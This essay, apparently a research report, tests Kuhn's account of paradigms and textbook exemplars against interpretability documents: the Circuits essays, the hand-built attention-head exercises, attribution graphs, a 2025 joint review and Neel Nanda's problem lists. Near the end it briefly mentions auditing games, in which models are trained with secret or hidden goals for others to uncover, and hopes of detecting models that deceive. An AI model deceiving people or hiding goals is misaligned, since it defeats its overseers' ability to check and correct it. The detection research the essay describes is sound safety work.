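# Do surveys, courses and open-problem papers show that interpretability has a canon?

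## What Kuhn said textbooks do, and how to look for it in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A network runs on millions or billions of numbers set by a training process, and even the people who build it cannot tell just by looking at them how it arrives at an answer. The field is young and has few textbooks, but it does have founding essays with exercises, lists of problems for beginners, a training course called ARENA, university syllabuses, review articles and a long joint statement of unsolved problems. Do these documents show that interpretability has a canon, a body of results, methods and problems that every newcomer must know?

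We ask whether interpretability has a canon because of an old argument about what textbooks do for a science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that students of a mature science learn a common set of model solutions from their textbooks and come away with a supply of problems they can expect to solve. He called what they share a paradigm. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability has one, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what Kuhn meant by the term.

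### Exemplars and puzzles

Kuhn used *normal science* to mean research based on past achievements that a particular community accepts, for a time, as the foundation of its practice. Textbooks recount those achievements, seldom in their original form, alongside successful applications. Before textbooks became popular in the early nineteenth century, certain famous books served a similar purpose, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry*. Each contained an achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival schools, and each left those followers many problems to solve. A field without textbooks may therefore still have something that serves in their place, so it is as sensible to look for a canon in a founding essay as in a syllabus.

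Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses of the word *paradigm* in Kuhn's book, and in a 1969 postscript he reduced them to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that a scientific community shares, from laws and techniques to values. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solved problem from which newcomers learn to recognise and solve similar ones. Kuhn called this an *exemplar* and thought it was philosophically the deeper idea.

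Kuhn compared a scientific exemplar to a court decision in the common law, which later judges extend and sharpen as they face harder cases. This differs from copying a pattern, as a pupil does when using *amo, amas, amat* to conjugate other Latin verbs. An exemplar may cover very little at first. A new paradigm attracts scientists because it succeeds on a few problems they already regard as acute and gives them hope of further success, and normal science is the long work of achieving that success.

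Kuhn called the problems of normal science *puzzles*, and his main example was the jigsaw. Everyone who starts a jigsaw knows that it has a solution. It also has rules. Every piece must be used, plain side down, and the pieces must interlock without forcing. A child who scatters the pieces to make a prettier picture has not solved it. Pieces drawn at random from two different jigsaws may have no solution, so they cannot test anyone's skill, and Kuhn would not count them as a puzzle. Urgent problems such as curing cancer or achieving a lasting peace often would not count either.

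Rules matter as much in the laboratory. Somebody who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light cannot stop at attaching numbers to spectral lines. He has to show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers are wavelengths. If a vagueness in the theory or an unexplained part of the apparatus gets in the way, his colleagues may well decide that he has measured nothing. (Interpretability researchers meet the same demand whenever a method attaches a label to some part of a network.)

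The rules also forbid some ways of solving a puzzle. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation at short distances. Kuhn says this would have set a new puzzle without solving the old one. Scientists kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it correctly. During normal science, such a failure is blamed on the scientist rather than the theory. Kuhn compares the scientist to a chess player trying out moves, which test the moves themselves and not the rules of chess.

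Kuhn thought that a community with such firm habits need not have written rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Stanley Cavell, a colleague at Berkeley, introduced him to the works of Ludwig Wittgenstein, from whom Kuhn borrowed the example of games. No set of characteristics belongs to all games and only to games, but people easily recognise a new game because it resembles others they know. Kuhn thought scientists recognise a legitimate problem in much the same way. They can agree that Newton or Maxwell permanently solved a problem while disagreeing about what makes the solution good.

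### Light before Newton

Kuhn's example of a field without common exemplars is the early study of light. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of light was generally accepted. Some writers thought it was particles given off by material bodies, some thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others explained it by something the eye sends out that acts on the medium. Each school drew support from its own metaphysics and emphasized the phenomena its theory explained best. It improvised explanations for the others or left them for later.

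Because writers on optics shared no common ground, each one rebuilt the field from its foundations. He was fairly free in his choice of experiments, since there was no standard list of things a theory of light had to explain. He also wrote for and against members of other schools about as much as he wrote about nature. Kuhn did not deny that these people were scientists, and he thought Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all of them, but he wrote that "the net result of their activity was something less than science." He called this condition pre-paradigmatic.

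The study of electricity followed the same pattern a little later. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity's nature as important experimenters. Then several experimenters who thought electricity was a fluid had the idea of bottling it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than anything else to win the field over to his theory.

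A paradigm can be incomplete, and its users can disagree, as long as the disagreement doesn't affect the tools they work with. Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but electricians adopted it anyway. After Robert Symmer proposed in 1759 that electricity was two fluids rather than one, they were split for many years. This did little harm, because both camps soon concluded that no experiment could tell the versions apart, and both kept using what Franklin had given them. Chemists after John Dalton similarly worked with his rules of combining proportions while arguing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

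Kuhn also thought scientists must commit to a theory beyond what the evidence has established. He imagined scientists so cautious that they trusted a theory only for the phenomena, and to the degree of precision, that experiments had already covered. No one could accuse them of overclaiming, but they would have no new puzzles or surprises, and he expected their community to return to something like its pre-paradigm state.

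Kuhn had written as though a field acquires its first paradigm when it matures. In the 1969 postscript, he said that the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms too, and that maturity changes the kind of paradigm. The new kind picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. This revision makes it harder to show that a young field like interpretability has a canon, because even if a course contains exemplars, they may be those of only one school.

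### What a student learns from f = ma

Kuhn thought that beginners learn very little about nature from the laws in a textbook chapter until they have done some problems, so the exercises at the end do more than let them practise what they have already learned.

Kuhn's example is Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). Suppose a sociologist finds that physicists all write and accept this formula without dispute. She has learned little, because she still does not know how a physicist picks out the relevant forces, masses and accelerations in an actual piece of apparatus. The student's task is harder still, because physicists rarely calculate with f = ma as it stands. Kuhn called it a law-sketch, and its form changes from one kind of problem to the next.

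For a body in free fall it becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

Here the only force is the body's weight, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The body has fallen a distance s, and d²s/dt² is the rate at which its speed changes. The mass m appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so heavy and light bodies fall with the same acceleration.

Now take a simple pendulum, a small weight on a string of length l that makes an angle θ with the vertical. The law becomes

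mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

which does not look much like the falling body. The string counteracts part of the weight, and only the part that acts along the arc, mg sin θ, speeds the bob up or slows it down. An angle has replaced the distance s, so the acceleration along the arc is l times the second derivative of θ. The minus sign is there because the force always pulls the bob back towards the lowest point. But the mass cancels once more, and the force is still nothing except weight. A student who notices this has begun to see the pendulum as a falling body that a string keeps to a circle.

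The next case is further off. When two oscillating bodies interact, the single law turns into a pair of equations, and Kuhn wrote out the first of them:

m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d)

The constants k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the bodies are pulled back as they move, and d is a fixed distance. The first body's equation of motion now includes the second body's position, s₂, so neither body's equation can be solved alone. For a gyroscope, the resemblance to f = ma is even harder to see.

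Students learn to write down the right version, often one that no book has shown them. Kuhn found a clue to how they do this in a common complaint. Students say they read the chapter and understood it perfectly, but could not do the problems at the end. They usually get past this by finding a way, with or without help, to see the new problem as like one they have met before. After enough of this, they see physical situations as other physicists see them. They could not fully state what they have learned as a set of rules, and Kuhn doubted that anyone else could.

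Working scientists do the same thing on a larger scale. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he came to see a pendulum with a point-like bob the same way. Christiaan Huygens then treated an extended pendulum as a collection of Galileo's point pendulums, which he imagined separating in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water leaving a tank like Huygens's pendulum, and used it to derive the long-sought speed of the jet. All three solutions use one law, which contemporaries usually put as "Actual descent equals potential ascent," but someone who knew those words and none of the problems could not have applied it.

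Interpretability researchers share a vocabulary, but the sociologist's difficulty with f = ma is a reason not to infer much from that. The field's exercises and worked examples are better evidence.

### Textbooks, rival books and the tidied past

Kuhn thought that education in the natural sciences differs from education in other fields. Music and painting students learn from other artists' works. Textbooks matter more in history, philosophy and the social sciences, but even elementary courses also assign original works, both classics and recent research. Students in those subjects therefore see the variety of problems their predecessors cared about, along with several incompatible answers that they must eventually judge for themselves.

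A physics student of Kuhn's day read little original scientific work before the third or fourth year of graduate school. Textbooks gave students everything they needed from Newton, Faraday, Einstein and Schrödinger, more briefly and more precisely. Kuhn called this a narrow and rigid education, probably more so than any other except orthodox theology. But he thought it prepared people almost perfectly to solve puzzles within a tradition, and much less well to find a fresh approach.

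He had already discussed that trade-off in "The Essential Tension: Tradition and Innovation in Scientific Research", a lecture he gave at a 1959 University of Utah conference on identifying creative scientific talent and cites in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In the book he argues that the community reconciles tradition with innovation. Rigid training makes individual scientists somewhat less original, but a group with firm expectations notices quickly when something goes wrong and can change course within a generation.

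Textbooks also make past scientists seem to have been working on today's problems all along, and anyone who uses textbooks as evidence has to allow for this. Their writers mention only the parts of earlier work that look like contributions to those problems, so each scientist seems to have added to the same project. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance proportional to the square of the elapsed time, but Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely refers to forces. Chemistry textbooks trace the modern idea of an element to a definition by Robert Boyle, who was paraphrasing a traditional notion in order to argue that no such thing exists. Scientists also describe their own careers this way. Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he came to his atomic theory, and in all three he described an early interest in the chemical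 problems that later made him famous.

Kuhn thought this was more than carelessness, because students who want to solve current puzzles have little use for past confusions. But textbooks have to be rewritten after each revolution, and the new ones conceal that it happened.

### Five questions to ask of a document

Kuhn wrote that historians who study a mature specialty find the same standard illustrations recurring in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. These are the community's paradigms, and around them lies a fringe of achievements whose status is still in doubt. Kuhn left no checklist for reading such material, so this report drew the five questions below from his account. Whether answers to them could ever prove that a field has a paradigm is a separate question.

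1. **Which solved results do the authors hold up as models?** The best candidates are results that a student has to work through and then imitate on a new case. A place in the bibliography counts for much less, since it requires nobody to see one problem as like another. A result also has to turn up in documents by different people, because an exemplar belongs to a group.

2. **Are the problems puzzles in Kuhn's sense?** There should be some reason to expect that accepted methods will solve the problem, and an agreed way to tell success from failure. Importance is beside the point. Kuhn noticed that social scientists often defend a choice of topic by the social value of an answer, and gave the causes of the business cycle as an example, while natural scientists almost never do. Much interpretability research has a practical motive in the safety of AI systems, so its problem lists could easily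 mix puzzles with problems that are merely urgent. One has to go through them entry by entry.

3. **What do they take as settled?** The thing to look for is whatever the authors use without defending. Kuhn observed that scientists with a secure paradigm stop justifying each concept they introduce and leave that to the writers of textbooks. A missing definition proves little by itself, given what he took from Wittgenstein about games. An open fight over a definition is more telling, because on his account arguments about methods and standards flourish before a field has a secure paradigm and again when it is about to lose one.

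4. **Do they present rival approaches as live?** A course that sets competing papers side by side and asks students to choose resembles Kuhn's picture of the social sciences. Symmer's two fluids are a warning against stopping there. If the rivals use the same tools and would accept the same demonstration, their dispute is compatible with normal science. If they disagree about what would count as a solution, they look more like the schools of optics.

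5. **Does the content survive revision?** Between revolutions a textbook's model problems should stay roughly where they are while new applications collect around them. Courses and reading lists on the web often go through several versions in a few years, which makes this possible to check. It is best to compare the versions themselves, since authors looking back tend to straighten the path. Reading the result is harder. If the core exercises have gone, the field may have had a small revolution, or it may never have had a core, and a change of syllabus looks the same in either case.

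Kuhn would first have identified the scientific community by looking at which people attend the same meetings, share drafts and cite one another. He proposed this in the postscript, after admitting that he had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. Such groups are small, typically perhaps a hundred people, and a revolution can take place among fewer than twenty-five. Agreement between two interpretability documents is therefore weaker evidence of a canon if the same few people wrote both.

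### The terms that interpretability documents use

Most of the work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. It processes text as a sequence of words and word fragments, in a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are its *activations*.

The *residual stream* is the running total of activations at each position in the text. Every layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. An *attention head* is a component that copies information from one position to another. Each layer contains several, and training gives each its own way of selecting which positions to copy from.

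A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents internally, such as the text being in French. The term has no agreed formal definition. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons (its individual computing units) by overlapping them. If that is right, a single neuron will usually respond to a mix of features.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction matches one feature.

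A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that someone claims carries out a particular task. Researchers often test such a claim with *activation patching*, in which they replace an internal activation with one from a run on a different input and check whether the output changes. If it does, the activation had some causal effect on the output.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

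## The Circuits essays and exercises, 2020 to 2025

Interpretability courses take much of their vocabulary from a series of essays that began at OpenAI in 2020 and continued at Anthropic. Chris Olah wrote most of the first essay, led the 2021 project that extended it to language models, and is an author of the 2025 paper that introduced attribution graphs. The documents published before a joint review in August 2025 therefore mostly record the views of one group of collaborators.

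### Three claims about a vision network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to study neural networks as early biologists studied tissue under a microscope, one neuron and one connection at a time. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims:

1. **Features** are the fundamental unit of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer.
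2. **Circuits** are features connected by weights. Like features, they can be rigorously studied and understood.
3. **Universality** holds, which means that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

"Zoom In" calls all three claims speculative. It compares them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. "Zoom In" also presents its claims partly as advice about how to look at a network, which makes them harder to refute than ordinary hypotheses.

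The evidence for at least a few features was good. The best case was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Images generated to excite one of these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited it most. The neurons also responded as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron's response gradually faded and the neuron for the next angle responded instead. The connections provided three more arguments. The incoming weights could be read as a method for detecting curves, later neurons used the output to detect things like circles and spirals, and weights that the researchers set by hand closely mimicked the trained ones. The researchers acknowledged that the neurons might still respond to something else in rare cases.

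Other neurons responded to unrelated things, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons *polysemantic* and considered them a major obstacle, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections.

Zoom In's first example of a circuit again involves curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one at the same angle form a small grid, and the positive weights in it trace out the curve. A larger circuit spans four layers and detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. In the third circuit, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads "car" over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which the essay gives as an example of superposition.

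They had much less evidence for universality, and called it anecdotal. Curve detectors and one other simple feature had appeared in several vision networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. They thought that if universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers might compile a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year."

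The curve detectors are the essay's best candidate for an exemplar. The essay notes that none of its seven arguments about them is specific to curves, so a newcomer could try the same arguments on another neuron.

Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", and credited Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, with pointing out the resemblance. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. The essay blurs one of Kuhn's distinctions by applying "extraordinary science" to any community without a paradigm, including one that never had one. Kuhn used the phrase for a mature science in crisis, whose members have at least all learned the same exemplars.

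Olah and colleagues thought evaluation was an especially hard problem. Some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted to test explanations on human users. Olah's group preferred the natural science standard that a claim about a network should be falsifiable. A circuit is small enough to meet this standard, since anyone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They hoped that circuits might become "a kind of epistemic foundation for interpretability."

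### Transformers, and weights written by hand

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to do for language models what the earlier project had done for vision, but they had to start much smaller. A transformer alternates attention layers with *MLP layers* (multilayer perceptrons), which are blocks of ordinary neurons. They studied toy models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

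Their main step was to rewrite what an attention head does as two separate operations. If x_j is the vector of activations at position j in the text, the head's output at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

A_ij is how much the head copies from position j to position i, and the head's *query-key* (QK) circuit determines it. W_V selects what to read at position j and W_O selects where to write it. Together they form the *output-value* (OV) circuit. In a one-layer model, both circuits can be expanded into enormous tables of words.

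The tables explain some odd behaviour. Suppose a single head attends to the word "keep" and makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely. Its QK circuit relates "keep" to the current word, "in" or "at", and its OV circuit relates "keep" to the next word, "mind" or "bay". Nothing in the head relates all three words, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors.

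In a model with two layers, heads can build on one another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes *induction heads* in such a model. These heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current word and copying what followed it. A software bug was later found to have hidden some of the connections between the model's heads, but the main connection behind the induction heads was still there after the bug was fixed.

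The paper has a companion set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic publishes this research. The researchers had found it helpful to write out an attention head's weights by hand, because doing so revealed any steps they had glossed over. In the first exercise, readers work out how two heads that each copy from the previous word can together retrieve information from two words back.

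Each word has a vector of 16 numbers, in dimensions 0 to 15, and each head can carry only four numbers at a time. Head 1 is in the first layer and head 2 in the second. We assume dimensions 8 to 15 start empty.

In the exercise, head 1 must copy dimensions 0–3 of the previous word into dimensions 8–11 of the current one. So W_V has four rows, each with a single 1, to pick out dimensions 0, 1, 2 and 3. W_O has four columns, each with a single 1, to put those numbers into dimensions 8, 9, 10 and 11. Their product, N₁ = W_O W_V, is a 16 × 16 matrix of zeros except for four 1s, which send dimension 0 to 8, 1 to 9, 2 to 10 and 3 to 11.

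**Head 2** should copy three numbers that belong to the previous word and one that head 1 has already moved there. Here it reads dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and writes them to 12, 13, 14 and 15. Other choices also work, as long as the head reads exactly one dimension that head 1 wrote to and three that head 1 did not. We call its product matrix N₂.

**Both together.** After the first layer, the word at position i holds x_i + N₁x_{i−1}. Head 2 copies from the word before it, which by now holds x_{i−1} + N₁x_{i−2}. After the second layer, position i therefore holds

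x_i + (N₁ + N₂)x_{i−1} + N₂N₁x_{i−2}

The last term comes from two words back, although neither head attends that far back. N₁ sends dimension 0 to dimension 8, and N₂ sends dimension 8 to dimension 15. N₁ moves the other three numbers into dimensions 9 through 11, which head 2 does not read, so N₂N₁ contains a single 1. If A, B and C are consecutive words and A has a 7 in dimension 0, then B has a 7 in dimension 8 after the first layer, and C has a 7 in dimension 15 after the second.

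The two heads can carry eight numbers between them, of which seven were used for the previous word and one for the word before that. Elhage and colleagues call such a combination of heads a *virtual attention head*.

The exercises are in some ways very like the problems at the end of a physics chapter. Solvers can check their own answers by multiplying out the matrices. The later exercises also depend on seeing one problem as like another. In the second, solvers build an induction head, which involves finding the previous word by rotating a vector that encodes position. In a later part they have to find the following word, and the hint is to use the same strategy. In the third exercise, they build an induction head in a transformer that encodes position differently, so the rotation trick no longer works.

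But Kuhn's student learns to find the forces in an actual pendulum, and these exercises include no trained network. The solver designs a mechanism, while an interpretability researcher mostly has to work out which mechanism is present in weights that nobody designed. The first exercise is especially remote from that work, because Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed very little to their own two-layer model, although they suspected that larger models might use them more.

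Writing weights by hand has a use in research, since it was one of the seven arguments for curve detectors in 2020. In that case, however, the researchers could compare their handwritten version with trained neurons. I think the 2021 exercises are good practice in the notation but only a partial substitute for Kuhn's exemplars.

### How attribution graphs replaced neurons

The 2021 framework left out MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had made little progress with these layers. In a February 2023 update, Olah attributed this difficulty to superposition and noted that other researchers had since found that typical neurons in language models were polysemantic too.

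Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to get around superposition. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team described trying them on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The features often matched particular ways of drawing a digit, but the team saw no clear sign that these were the network's "true features" rather than just clusters of similar images. The team knew of no one who could explain mechanistically how even these tiny networks worked once they had a hidden layer. It left open whether features in general were "just a pragmatically useful abstraction."

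They were also experimenting with a variant, now called a *transcoder*, that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few features at a time. This puts the layer's computation in a form that the 2021 mathematics can handle. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on transcoders. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as a model produced one output.

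1. **Train a substitute for the MLP layers.** Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features.
2. **Swap it in.** In an 18-layer research model, the version with the substitute agreed with the original about the most likely next word or word fragment on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.
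3. **Patch the substitute for one prompt.** The researchers freeze the attention patterns at the values that the original model computed, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as *error nodes*. The output now matches exactly, but only for this prompt.
4. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the errors and the candidate outputs. The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the strength a_s × w_st, where a_s is how active s is and w_st is the weight that links them. All the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
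5. **Prune and label it.** An algorithm can remove about nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name them.
6. **Test it on the original model.** They suppress or amplify a group of features and check whether the effects are those the graph predicts.

For the prompt "36+59=", one set of paths in Haiku's graph computes the rough size of the answer while another computes its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was that of 9+9. This result fits the two-path account, but suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92. The researchers advised readers to be skeptical of such numerology.

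Step 3 comes from the 2021 framework, which also froze attention patterns to study the rest of the model. The graph shows what information the heads moved, but it omits the QK circuits, so it cannot explain why they moved it from one place and not another. The substitute may also reach the right answer through a different computation from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the patched substitute and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but became less similar with each further layer.

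### What five organisations could reproduce

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuits Research Landscape: Results and Perspectives* on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. Later that month, Georgia Tech's event notice *Reviewing "The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape"* (2025) invited "aspiring researchers" to a talk on the paper and described the paper as an effort to summarise the state of the field.

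The replications in the review were not fully independent. Four of its authors had also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, and Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method. However, EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own software. Lindsey and colleagues report that the new versions reproduced many of the original findings, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. The models were smaller than Haiku, and their mechanisms were often less interesting.

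Two-step reasoning was one finding that carried over. When Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph showed features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", along with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Lin showed that when a user suppressed the Texas features in a graph of this kind, the model answered Albany, the capital of New York, and when the user added a California feature, it answered Sacramento. He called this strong evidence for the explanation but not proof.

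Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a more demanding test because it applies the method to a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the older model GPT-2 tends to continue with a number above 11. The graph contained sensible features, such as one that responds to years ending in numbers near 11, suppresses anything lower and promotes anything higher. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. Overall, the graph differed somewhat from the earlier explanation. Lindsey and colleagues think this is probably because transcoders favour narrow features that respond to only a few inputs.

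I find this the most informative result in the review. A solved problem should be a good test of a new method, and here the method found something recognisable, but the result did not show which description of the mechanism was better.

Four teams divided the work of comparing eleven types of transcoder, which is the part of the review that most resembles normal science. They scored each type mainly by how much of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than the simpler kind that works on one layer at a time. However, improving one measure of success could worsen another. One round of extra training brought the substitute model's predictions closer to the original model's but lowered the score slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the researchers did not pursue it.

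Lindsey and colleagues picked out three limitations:

- **Transcoders can "shatter" geometry.** Other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show something like a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of digits.
- **A graph covers one prompt.** It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.
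- **Error nodes often get in the way.** In many graphs there are so many of them that nobody can trace the important circuits.

They left the older problem of attention to future work, and there has since been progress on it. In April 2026, Neuronpedia began to support graphs with interpretable attention for one small model, using a method from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University.

### What became of the three claims

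The review still assumes that features are the right thing to look for, but hardly anyone in this line of work now expects to find them in single neurons. Researchers get them from a transcoder, which they have to train and which can make mistakes of its own. Features are also harder to call the *fundamental* unit if splitting a model into them can destroy a helix that the model uses. The 2024 question about true features and useful abstractions remains unanswered.

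The idea of a circuit has changed more. In 2020, a circuit was a piece of the network itself, made of its weights, and it was supposed to hold for any input. An attribution graph describes a substitute network on one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. They also no longer hope that circuits will be a foundation for everything else. They expect "a patchwork of conceptual models and tools", as in biology, and they give a lot of credit to researchers who simply observe how models behave.

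The review never mentions universality by name. The Dallas result suggests that different language models can share a mechanism, but nobody in the review presents it as a test of universality or withdraws the claim. Researchers who move a method from one model to the next every few months rely on some version of universality.

Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey, who wrote the section on future work, do use the word *paradigm*. They distinguish progress "within this paradigm", meaning attribution graphs, from alternative strategies such as reading a model's written reasoning or tracing an answer back to the training data. They present these as different ways to form a hypothesis. Researchers can often test a hypothesis from any of them by interfering with the model, so the rivalry looks more like the dispute over whether electricity was one fluid or two than like the one between the schools of optics.

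On evaluation, though, the field had not got much further than Olah and colleagues had in 2020. Nanda and Lindsey were still asking which "objectively verifiable" tasks would measure understanding, and they worried that benchmarks could mislead. Their most promising suggestion was a set of auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret, from a hidden word to a complex hidden goal, and another team tries to find it. A few such games already existed. In these games somebody knows there is an answer, which Kuhn required of a puzzle and which isn't true of most questions about a trained network.

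## Neel Nanda's problem lists and study guides, 2022 to 2025

Neel Nanda helped write the 2021 framework for transformers and now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He has also spent years advising newcomers on what to read and which problems to try. He revises this advice in public and usually gives his reasons, so readers can see what one influential researcher kept and dropped.

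### Two hundred problems for beginners

In December 2022, Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for people looking for a first project. He divided the problems into nine categories. The first three are toy language models of one to four layers, real language models (including ones as small as GPT-2 Small), and networks trained on a single algorithmic task such as addition. The rest are superposition, changes during training, tools and techniques, image classifiers, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models represent.

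Nanda graded the problems by difficulty, though he called the grades rough guesses:

- A problems suit beginners, who might need a few days to two weeks once they have some background.
- B problems are approachable but would probably take several weeks.
- C problems are harder or vaguer, and could fill a two- or three-month internship.
- D problems are ambitious ideas that somebody would first have to turn into a project.

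The posts also contain research tips, warnings about common mistakes and links to tools, especially TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for inspecting GPT-style models. Nanda told readers to pick a problem that excited them and not to mind if the project failed, as long as they learned something. Jay Bailey copied the problems into a public spreadsheet, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (a 2025 paper has the same name), with columns for existing work and for people who wanted help.

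Nanda chose problems he thought beginners could make progress on, and warned that he had left out many important ones that were less concrete. Kuhn thought scientists choose puzzles in much the same way. Nanda hoped interpretability would eventually show whether a model does a task well because its goal is to help or because it is deceiving people, but he did not expect beginners to start with that question.

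### Sorting, adding and adding again

A puzzle in Kuhn's sense needs accepted methods and an agreed way to recognise success. Three of Nanda's problems, from easiest to hardest, meet this standard to different degrees.

In Problem 3.1, from the category *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, beginners train a small transformer to continue a list such as 4 6 2 9 with its sorted version, 2 4 6 9, and then work out how it does so. Nanda called this kind of work "interpretability on easy mode", because the researcher knows exactly what the right answers are. The tools for it already existed, but the problem lacks a standard for how much of the network's behaviour an explanation must cover. Within a year, sorting had become something like a textbook exercise. In *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, McDougall (2023) challenged newcomers to decipher a "sorted list model", one of several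 challenges to go with the first chapter of the ARENA course.

The second problem is to reverse-engineer a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. Nanda asked whether its method was related to one that he and his colleagues had found in a network trained on *modular* addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network also treated numbers as angles, and it combined them with identities such as

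cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Carries make ordinary addition awkward for a network that writes its answer from left to right. In 12345 + 67890 = 80235, the first digit is 8 rather than 7 only because a carry from the hundreds passes through the thousands. Nanda had also noticed that a network learning this task improved in sudden jumps, one for each digit. In *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, Philip Quirke reported that the order of the jumps varied between training runs, and proposed an explanation and ways to test it.

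*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) contains a fuller answer. The network works on each digit separately and in parallel, and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. The researchers predicted from this account that the network would do badly on a rare kind of sum, and an experiment confirmed the prediction. This is a good test of success, but the researchers had to devise it themselves.

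Problem 2.37, rated C, reads in full: "How does addition work? (Focus on 2-digit)". It is about larger language models, which learn addition along with everything else, and it gives no method or test. It now has at least two answers, the paths in Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36+59 and the helix that other researchers found. Nobody has settled how the two descriptions fit together. But the helix looks a lot like the clock from modular addition, so a student who had worked through modular addition would have had some idea what to look for.

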